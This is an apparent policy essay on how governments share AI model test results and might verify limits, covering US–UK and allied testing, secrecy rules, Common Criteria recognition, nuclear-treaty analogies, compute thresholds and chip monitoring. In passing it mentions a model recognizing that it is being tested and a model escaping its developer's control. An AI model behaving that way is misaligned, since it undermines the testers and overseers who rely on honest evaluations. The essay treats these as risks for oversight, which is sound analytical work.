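In 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI. Their AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and would look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024). Late that year the institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both.

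Both institutes then changed their emphasis and their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. A broader technology agreement in September 2025 again treated them as partners, but by December newspapers were reporting that Washington had paused it over unrelated trade disputes. It is unclear how much of the 2024 memorandum still operates. The institutes' cooperation depended on relations between the two governments, which they do not control.

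In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would also work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, while keeping its relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). She said other countries had taken an interest after AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. This suggests an alternative for B, which can compare A's findings with those of a third country if that country has tested the same model with the developer's consent.

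Britain agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities, evaluation practice and research findings with Australia, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*, from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a similar memorandum between those two countries on exchanging information about risks, methods and evaluations. Neither announcement commits one government to act on another's test results.

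The agreement that comes closest to recognition is the one that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists work in three areas:

- On standards, the two countries will collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices" and identify priorities for common international standards.
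- On information, they will share more, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- On technical work, their institutes will hold regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

In the announcement, "recognition" applies to security practices. Nothing in it would require Canada to accept a British judgment on a model, or Britain to accept a Canadian one. Interoperable standards are also looser than harmonized ones, since they can differ as long as a firm or regulator can work with both.

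Progress on staff exchanges has been slow. In 2024 the UK and Canada said they would put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. The 2026 text refers to "exploring" staff exchanges. This may mean a new and more sensitive kind of posting, but after two and a half years staff exchanges are still not routine, even between two very close allies.

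Britain and Canada can receive secret evidence through the intelligence channel, using secure systems, cleared officials and handling rules that intelligence agencies have built up over decades. The European Commission has the clearest legal power of any foreign authority to withdraw an American model from sale, but it cannot use this channel because the EU is outside the Five Eyes. Britain's institute depends on developers' consent to test their models. As a result, the officials most likely to see secret evidence about a foreign model have little power to act on it, while the Commission may never see it.

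### What leaves the test room

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing will take place in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members at its launch in 2024 included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

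Having weapons scientists test a model that does not refuse their questions is a good way to find out what it can do, because refusals do not hide its abilities and the scientists can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The lack of refusals and the scientists' expertise also make the results hard to share.

Suppose A tests Kestrel in this way for its knowledge of weapons. The scientists base the tasks on classified work because they need to know the right answers to mark Kestrel's. A correct answer puts a weapons secret in the transcript, and the marks on a wrong answer show where the error lies, which is nearly as useful to someone building the weapon. Officials therefore classify the tasks, transcripts and marks. For outsiders they write a short conclusion, perhaps that Kestrel gives no significant help beyond what is already available.

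B's regulator receives that conclusion without the evidence behind it. It cannot see how many attempts the testers allowed, which version of the model they examined, or whether the model seemed to recognize the test. It also cannot easily use a warning, because it has no transcript to verify the warning.

Commercial secrecy can also make it harder for allies to share information. After Britain launched its institute, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said it would share information about its testing and the results with Canada. She would not say publicly which models it was testing, because that was commercially sensitive, according to The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*. A government can release its own secrets but usually needs a company's permission to share that company's secrets.

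### Who controls a shared secret

Suppose A trusts B enough to send the full record. Intelligence agencies normally share information under originator control, which means the agency that supplied it decides what the recipient may do with it. B may read the record, but without A's consent it may not pass it to another country, publish it, or sometimes even show it to other parts of its own government. This rule makes sharing possible, since few agencies would hand over a source's report if the recipient could forward it.

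The secrecy rule fits a regulator's work badly. If B's regulator restricts Kestrel because of A's record, the developer will ask why and may sue. In court, B would have to either disclose the evidence, breaking its promise to A, or defend its decision without it. B also could not warn a neighbouring country that is about to connect Kestrel to its power grid. Even within B, the official who reads the record might not be allowed to explain it to the colleague who runs the hospitals.

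British courts have faced this conflict. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarizing American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a detainee. The foreign secretary had objected that publication would break the control principle and damage intelligence sharing with the United States. The court ordered it partly because an American judge had already made similar facts public. Parliament responded in 2013 with a law that lets civil courts hear such evidence in closed session, without the other party. A regulator could use a similar procedure for Kestrel, but the developer would have to defend its product against evidence it could not see.

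### Why a state might keep a finding to itself

So far A has wanted to tell B as much as it safely could. It may have reasons to say less.

Suppose Kestrel finds an undisclosed flaw in a widely used brand of router during a test. If A tells B, both countries can protect their networks, and the manufacturer will soon repair the flaw everywhere. But A's intelligence agency may be using the flaw to spy on a rival, and the repair would end its access.

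Secrecy about a software flaw has already hurt a US ally. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the NSA, one of which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organizations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted hospitals across England. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, those hospitals would have had much longer to install the patch.

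A may also want the capability. Carter's *UK, US, and Canada Collab on AI and Cyber Research for Defence* describes an agreement for the three countries to research, develop, test and evaluate AI and cyber technologies for defence together. They want to reduce technological risks so that new capabilities can enter operational use as quickly as possible. A government that learns that Kestrel is unusually good at breaking into networks might reasonably want both to warn its allies of the danger and to develop the capability before others hear of it.

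Allies are more tempted to hide some risks than others. A gains little by hiding that Kestrel can help a novice make a contagious virus, because an outbreak in B would soon reach A. A also gains little by hiding signs that a model is escaping its developer's control. The temptation is strongest for hacking, where A can use the finding immediately and the damage from hiding it may seem limited or distant, even though allies' computer networks are connected and weak defences in B can harm A.

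B's regulator cannot observe any of this, which lowers the value of every reassuring report. Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Kestrel has a particular dangerous ability. A's testers would find the ability 60% of the time if it exists, and they never raise a false alarm. When A withholds a finding, B receives the same clean summary as if the testers had found nothing.

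| What A does with dangerous findings | Chance that Kestrel is dangerous, given a clean report |
|---|---|
| Passes on all of them | 4.3% |
| Withholds half | 7.2% |
| Withholds all | 10% |

In the first row, a clean report means either that Kestrel is harmless (90%) or that it is dangerous and the testers missed it (10% × 40% = 4%), so the remaining chance of danger is 4 ÷ 94. If A withholds everything it finds, B learns nothing from its reports. The figures are invented, but B would have the same problem with real ones, because a clean report looks the same in all three rows. Better testers would not help if their superiors were unwilling to share the results.

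### The Common Criteria

Governments already recognize each other's security judgments about products such as firewalls and smart cards. They use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating how well these products resist attack. The manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to examine the product, and a national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Other participating countries can then buy the product without evaluating it again.

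The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL), according to the European Commission's regulation on the subject. A higher level means evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but it does not guarantee that the product is safer. *The Common Criteria* (2008) describes EAL 2 as suitable for buyers who need low to moderate assurance when the complete development record is not readily available. At EAL 4, evaluators also review the design methodically. Older figures in UT Austin's course notes, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, are $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL 2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL 4.

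Recognition first expanded and then shrank.

| Arrangement | Highest level that members recognize |
|---|---|
| Early recognition in the 1990s | EAL 3, with EAL 4 to follow |
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), May 2000 | EAL 4 |
| Revised CCRA, September 2014 | EAL 2, or certificates that follow a jointly written profile |
| European group (SOG-IS), 2010 | EAL 4, and up to EAL 7 for two kinds of device |

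The 1990s limit comes from the NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the course notes record that 26 governments later recognized evaluations up to EAL 4. The revised terms took effect when members ratified them on 8 September 2014, and BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* sets them out for Germany. A profile lists the security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories write a "collaborative" profile together.

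The members agreed on the change in Paris in September 2012. The CCRA's *Vision Statement* argued that recognition should rest on the level that all members could achieve, with comparable, reproducible and affordable results. It also called for improving the security of ordinary commercial products without severely raising their price or delaying them. Every member supported the joint profiles, but two objected to limiting all other certificates to EAL 2, as the CCRA recorded at the time.

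An example illustrates the case for the lower limit. Two laboratories that run the same list of checks on a firewall should get the same result, but if they attack it as a resourceful intruder would, their results depend on how inventive their staff are. Certificates from different laboratories therefore mean much the same thing when they are based on the checklist, but may not when they are based on the attack.

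### The smaller European group

SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) shows what recognition at higher assurance levels required. It began with eight countries, including France, Germany and Britain. Its preamble acknowledges that IT products are too complex for even the most careful criteria to cover every case, so experts have to use their judgment. The members recognize each other's certificates for all products up to EAL 4. For higher levels, they agree on specific technical domains and require extra proof of competence from each certification body. The two such domains are smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes, where recognition goes up to EAL 7, according to ANSSI, the French cyber security agency.

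The group's rules match B's requirements for A's testers quite well:

- Existing members must agree unanimously before they accept a new certification body, and they follow one of its certifications from the inside first.
- They accept only one body per member and exclude purely commercial bodies, because the agreement rests on trust between governments.
- At least two experienced members should reassess each body every five years or so.
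- Members must promptly report any coming change that might affect their ability to meet the conditions.
- Members also work on common documents about methods of attack, which a body must apply if it wants recognition at the higher levels.

Even among these countries, a member may refuse to recognize a certificate if the product would protect classified information. Members may also make separate agreements for sensitive government systems.

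The Common Criteria therefore only partly support the claim that secrecy limits recognition. Secrecy explains the exception for classified uses, but the published reason for the EAL 2 cap is that members could not produce comparable results at higher levels. B's regulator had the same difficulty with unclassified tests of Kestrel, so even if CAISI declassified everything, B would still have trouble comparing its tests with anyone else's.

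The precedent is also more encouraging than the cap suggests. A small group reached the highest level in two narrow fields by sharing its methods of attack and checking one another's work. Allied governments could try the same with hacking tests for AI, where testers can see whether an attack succeeded. They could start by recognizing simpler evidence more widely, such as an audit of how a developer stores its parameters. But a smart card is a small device with a fixed design, so the laboratory can examine the exact version that customers will get, whereas developers change frontier models constantly.

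A tighter group can also make recognition harder for countries outside it. The EU has built its own certification scheme on SOG-IS. Eurosmart (2024), an industry association, warned that international recognition remained very uncertain under the new scheme, and asked member states to keep honouring the CCRA until the EU had an equivalent agreement with other countries.

### Partial remedies and their costs

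B could post an official with a security clearance to A's testing body. The official would see the methods and perhaps the results, and could judge whether the testers were competent and their summaries fair. Allies already exchange military and intelligence officers this way. Suitable officials would be hard to find, because few experts in testing AI have a clearance, and getting one can take many months. Under originator control, the official might be unable to tell the regulator more than "I have seen the evidence and I agree with the conclusion". Even that would be valuable, because the official answers to B. But A could ask the official to leave for the most sensitive sessions, and someone who works alongside A's testers for years may become reluctant to criticize them.

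Joint testing goes further, because both countries then hold the evidence from the start. The American and British institutes showed in 2024 that this can work before a model's release. It is hardest for the most dangerous capabilities, where it is most needed, because each side has to show the other its tasks, and a government will not put its best weapons questions or its unreported software flaws into a shared test. The developer must also agree to let more people use a version of its model without safeguards. The ten-country exercises on public models avoided most of these problems by keeping to less dangerous subjects.

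Under graded sharing, A would give different partners different amounts of information. The public might get a paragraph, allied regulators a standard form, and a few cleared officials the record itself. The form could give the exact version of the model, the categories of risk, the number of attempts and the date. A could usually disclose all of these without revealing a task. The form could also have a box that says "we hold a further finding that we cannot share". If A ticked it honestly, the box would help B a great deal by distinguishing a clean report from one with findings withheld. However, a spy who saw the box ticked beside "hacking" would know where to look. Countries on the lower grades would probably also get their information later.

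A can sometimes share the remedy but keep the reason secret. It might tell B to keep Kestrel away from a certain type of industrial controller until a certain date, without saying what the model did to one. Governments already issue cyber security advice in this form. B could easily follow the advice if it concerned one controller for two months, but would find it much harder to shut a model out of all its hospitals because of an unexplained warning.

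Summary certificates are the least demanding remedy, and the only one open to countries with no cleared staff. A's testing body would certify that Kestrel had passed a defined set of tests, and B would accept the certificate as it might accept one for a firewall. B would be relying entirely on A's competence and candor, so the arrangement would need some outside check. Under SOG-IS, other members regularly examine the certifying body. A could also open its old files, since many hacking results are no longer sensitive once a developer has retired a model and manufacturers have repaired the flaws it found. Allies could then compare what A told them at the time with what it knew. This would detect a habit of withholding, though possibly a year or two too late for the models concerned. Weapons results would have to stay secret for much longer.

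Most of these remedies give more people access to sensitive material. A testing body is an attractive target for spies even before anyone shares its findings. It may have access to several rival developers' most capable models with the safeguards removed, and it has records of what each model can do and details of unrepaired flaws. A single breach could therefore expose the secrets of every developer whose models it tests. The Shadow Brokers leak showed that even the NSA could lose control of its own tools.

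Suppose each testing site has a 2% chance a year of a serious leak, independently of the others. If six allies each test the same material, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, compared with 2% if only one country tests it. In the earlier example, a second team raised the chance of finding a dangerous ability from 60% to 84%, and a third would raise it to about 94%. Each additional team improves detection by less than the one before, but adds almost as much risk of a leak. That favours a few strong teams with observers from other countries over a full testing body in every allied country.

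Testers could reduce the danger by leaving the parameters with the developer and testing the model over a secure connection. But the developer could then see the questions, including the classified ones, unless it agreed not to record them and the government could confirm that it had not. If A wants to keep its weapons questions from a private company, it may have to hold its own copy of the model and guard that copy as carefully as the questions.

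## Reciprocal limits and verification between rivals

Now suppose that Kestrel's developer is based in a country that B's armed forces regard as a likely enemy. Country A may have the same law as before and equally skilled testers. Even an ally might withhold a finding, but a rival has more to gain from doing so because it wants its own models to pull ahead of B's. A rival also has less of a relationship with B to damage by breaking a promise, so B has less reason to trust A's word.

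### What it costs to rely on another state

Let q be the probability that the other state keeps its obligation. Let d be the probability that B detects a breach in time to do something about it, and L the loss B suffers from a breach that it does not detect in time. B suffers this loss only if the other state breaks its word and B misses it, so the expected cost of relying on the other state is:

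(1 − q) × (1 − d) × L

Suppose L is 1,000 and the agreement is worth 10 to B, in the same units. With an ally for which q = 0.99 and d = 0.5, B's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, so B gains by relying on it. With a rival for which q = 0.7 and d is the same, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 150, fifteen times what the agreement is worth. To bring that loss below 10, B would need d to exceed about 0.967.

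| Chance that the other state complies (q) | Detection B needs (d) | Share of breaches B can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None; B breaks even without any monitoring | All |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 in 50 |

The size of L matters as much as the degree of trust. If the obligation concerned a chatbot for hotel bookings and L were 20, the expected loss from relying on the rival would be only 3, even with d at 0.5. So states that distrust each other can still accept one another's tests for ordinary products, as they do for many goods.

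Better detection also raises q, the probability that the rival complies, because a state that expects B to catch it has less reason to cheat. Suppose the rival would gain 300 from an undetected breach and lose 100 to retaliation if caught. At a detection rate d of 0.5, its expected payoff from cheating is 150 − 50 = 100. At 0.9, it is 30 − 90 = −60, so a government weighing only these payoffs would comply. If better detection raised q from 0.7 to 0.9, B would need a detection rate of 0.9 instead of 0.967.

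The formula generously treats a breach that B detects in time as harmless, which is true only if B can then stop or offset it. L should also include only the loss B suffers because it relied on the promise, for instance by holding back its own developers or neglecting its defences. If the rival would have built the dangerous model anyway, B would have suffered much of the damage even without an agreement.

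### From a promise to proof

Nuclear agreements have reached high detection rates through five steps: declaration, monitoring, inspection, judgment and response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them to civilian nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

Each country declares its nuclear plants and how much uranium and plutonium they hold. The agency monitors the material with seals, cameras and accounting records, and its inspectors visit to count and measure it. The agency decides how closely to check using thresholds for quantity and time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant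 quantity within one month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

Inspectors can have a good chance of detecting a violation without measuring everything. If a store holds 100 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, a government that wants one bomb's worth has to empty eight of them. Inspectors who open 25 cans, chosen at random so that the government cannot predict which ones, have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty.

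Sampling only helps if the country has declared the store. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

If the figures are inconsistent, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, judges whether the country has broken its obligations and can report the case to the UN Security Council. Governments then decide how to respond. In 1992 inspectors' samples from North Korea contradicted its plutonium declaration, and in 1993 the board reported the case to the Council. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

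New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, followed the same steps with no agency in between. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other of movements. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A joint commission discussed disputes.

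Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting that November and agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

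The IAEA's full safeguards do not apply to the five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-armed, including the United States and China. These countries open only the civilian plants they choose. An agreement to restrain the two leading AI powers would be more like New START, a difference that people who call for "an IAEA for AI" tend to overlook. China never belonged to New START.

### What an AI treaty could limit

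A treaty would need a measurable quantity to limit, and most proposals choose training compute, which EU and American laws already use as a threshold. The usual reasons, given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), are that training needs large sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and two sides can compare the number of operations.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can use simple arithmetic to work out the most training computation the site could have done since the last visit. If one specialized chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, while a cluster of 10,000 needs about 230 days.

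Agreeing on the limit is harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals since 2023 and found thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may develop models, and one adds a third, a ban on all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a weak model by any current standard, and the ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ would cover most of what the leading companies now sell.

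Governments have been moving toward higher thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, notes that South Korean and Chinese documents both use a marker near 10²⁶ for the most advanced systems, and it reports a proposal for an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A shared definition would be useful, but it would not commit governments to staying below the threshold.

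A treaty could instead limit capability, for example by forbidding any model that can help a novice make a pathogen. This would target the danger much more directly. But inspectors would have to rely on tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that evaluations cannot currently be used to certify that a system is safe. If allies struggle to share the results of weapons tests, a rival is very unlikely to hand over a model with its safeguards removed for the other side's weapons scientists to test.

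Limits on internal use would matter most to governments that fear a race. Such a limit might bar a developer from letting models do unsupervised research on their successors. But from outside the building, a chip doing that research looks much like a chip answering customers' questions, and the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. A compute limit is the easiest of the three to verify but the least precise indicator of danger.

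### What inspectors could observe

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rated each for readiness. The top rating means working prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. The lower ratings cover plausible ideas without a prototype and pure speculation. The five monitoring methods rank as follows.

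| Method | What it could show | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Which customers use many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Automatic classification of workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; near-term against one who evades |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is behind a large purchase of computing time | Near-term |
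| Power monitoring | Whether a large computing site is running | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognizing AI training |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research and development |

The first row gives only limited support for a treaty between rivals, because a government can order cloud companies to open their records only on its own territory. It would have to get a rival's records from the rival, which could edit them first, and those records would leave out any data centre that the rival's army runs for itself.

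Workload classifiers have the same weakness. They examine power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is, and in one set of tests they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the job. Even without disguise, if a country ran 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of them secret training runs, a classifier that caught 95% of the secret runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of which would be false alarms. A flag alone would therefore be too weak to support an accusation of breaking a treaty.

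Power use is harder to disguise in very large training runs. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would go unnoticed in any city. Belfield expected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Satellites can also find undeclared data centres by their heat. But a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

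Counting operations inside the chip would answer the question much more directly. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks with use, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. In another design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The cheapest option adapts the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with.

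None of this meets the standard a treaty would require. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. If the firms started in January 2027, the meters would be common somewhere between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces a limit are the tools a treaty between rivals needs most, and they are among the least mature.

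Each side would also suspect that a monitoring circuit in the other's chips hid a back door. Designers have suggested using open-source designs for the security hardware, which both governments could examine, but someone would still have to confirm that the factory followed them. Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, much as an IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent it.

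Combining several weak methods could reach the detection rate a rival requires. If four methods each have a 60% chance of catching a secret training run, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97.4%, just above the 96.7% in the earlier example. But independence is doubtful, because a developer that splits its training among many small sites makes power readings, satellite images and the workload classifier less effective all at once.

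### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a treaty on chips, both built up from domestic law. Governments would first require their developers to give notice of frontier training runs, protect the models from theft, and report on how they use large data centres. The agency would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. It would run joint evaluations, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether states apply them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also have to spread the benefits of AI by promoting research and access.

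The chip treaty, which he calls the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to join because uncertified states could not import the most advanced chips, much as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. To enforce this, members would register each chip under a unique identifier, track each change of owner, and audit owners at random. Later chips would have built-in security features.

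A registry would let inspectors sample chips as the IAEA samples cans of nuclear material. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the work. If a developer had secretly diverted 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random test of 25 would include at least one diverted chip about 93% of the time. The sample would never include chips missing from the registry, and Iraq's nuclear programme escaped notice because of a similar gap.

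Belfield's best argument concerns the supply chain. He reports that the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. That gives the chip-making countries great influence over most of the world, but less over China, the member an agreement would most need, because access to foreign chips is a weaker inducement for a state that expects to do without them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence because China was building its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

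### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that could start smaller, with governments adopting some parts immediately and adding others as the science improves. A developer could build a model above an agreed compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security against theft, and how the developer makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

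The audits of security and management may matter most between rivals, because governments could agree more easily on whether a company followed its procedures, as in the Illinois audits, than on what a test score means.

The treaty's effect depends on who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues describe one school that wants tests dramatic enough to convince any policymaker that a model is dangerous, such as a trial in which novices try to carry out steps toward a bioweapon. Another school would require the developer to prove that its model is safe. If those who want a pause bear the burden, the treaty will rarely stop anything, but placing it on the developer would amount to a ban, because today's tests could hardly ever clear a frontier model.

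Between rivals, this would quickly become a fight over votes. If the network paused an American developer and let a Chinese one continue, the American government would ask who had cast the deciding vote and whether they had seen the same evidence about both. The present network of institutes does not settle this, since China was not among its founders. A pause that bound both countries' leading developers at once would be easier to defend, but then a single failed test in one country would stop work in the other, giving each side a reason to hope that the test was too lenient.

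### Transparency against security

The most serious objection to any such treaty also applies to arms control in general. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side complies, but monitoring also reveals information that an enemy could use in an attack. If the monitoring needed to reassure one side would endanger the other, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer to stop arming. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, the great-power arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

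The argument applies well to AI, because the information needed to verify limits could also help a rival. A registry of chips and their locations would also be a list of targets for missiles or hackers. Training logs could show a competitor how to build the same model more cheaply. An inspector with access to a model's parameters might also be able to steal them, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count warheads.

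Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw AI safety talks with China as a valuable source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as an argument for Washington to take part, but it can also give Chinese officials a reason to say little.

The main reply is that inspectors can learn a narrow fact without learning anything else sensitive. Covers on the warheads let American and Russian inspectors count them without seeing their design, and an auditor could use the cryptographic puzzle to check whether a chip was available without learning what it had been doing. Large data centres are also already visible in satellite photographs, so a government that declares a site drawing hundreds of megawatts reveals little new to its rival.

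This reply works well for the number and location of chips, and therefore for a compute limit. It works much less well for capability and internal use, because the evidence for those is in the model and the logs. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that rivals could soonest accept the obligations that constrain the danger least precisely. An international agency such as the IAEA could reduce the problem by doing the verification, but a government that feared spies would still have to admit the agency's staff.

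### Software progress, dual use and delay

Better software lets developers get the same result from less computing, so a fixed compute limit loosens every year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would then train it in about 26 days instead of 230, and an inspector who saw no run above the limit would correctly report no violation.

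Negotiators can lower the threshold as software improves. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a yearly meeting to revise it and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. But every cut brings more companies and sites under inspection, including smaller ones that are easier to hide. The very largest clusters will probably always produce the most capable models, so a threshold that covers only them would still protect a government that mainly fears falling behind. It would not protect against a pathogen made with help from a weaker model, which would be just as deadly. Belfield says his proposals would be much less motivating if scaling failed or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

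The chips also have many legitimate uses, and the same data centre can run a hospital's software and design weapons on the same day with no change to its hardware. Nuclear material is dual-use too, but inspectors need to check only whether any has gone missing, because a state has to take uranium out of the civilian system to put it in a bomb. A treaty on training runs applies the same logic by controlling how a model is created and leaving its later uses alone. If the treaty exempted military data centres, a government could move a forbidden run into one. Covering them would require each army to admit its rival's inspectors, as the missile forces did under New START.

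Finally, treaties are slow. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first START treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991. At least one AI company was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and on-chip meters would arrive years after that even if work began now.

New START took only about a year to negotiate because both sides had spent more than a decade inspecting each other's missiles under the first START treaty. Building methods and habits takes most of the time, and governments can begin that work before they agree on any limit. They could test workload classifiers on each other's public clusters, agree on how to describe a chip in a registry, or fund the development of meters. Civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with similarly narrow, practical measures, according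 to GCSP's article. Ansari warns that time is limited, because the period in which a few firms control chip manufacturing is closing and the research may take about as long as that period lasts.

### Where the United States and China stand

As of December 2026, the two countries have a dialogue, an emergency channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI. They have not announced any limits on training, capability or internal use, and neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

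The US and Chinese presidents agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal covers incidents that threaten national security, and that mistrust is among the main obstacles to it. Americans have also accused Chinese developers of stealing AI technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the September meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in 2024.

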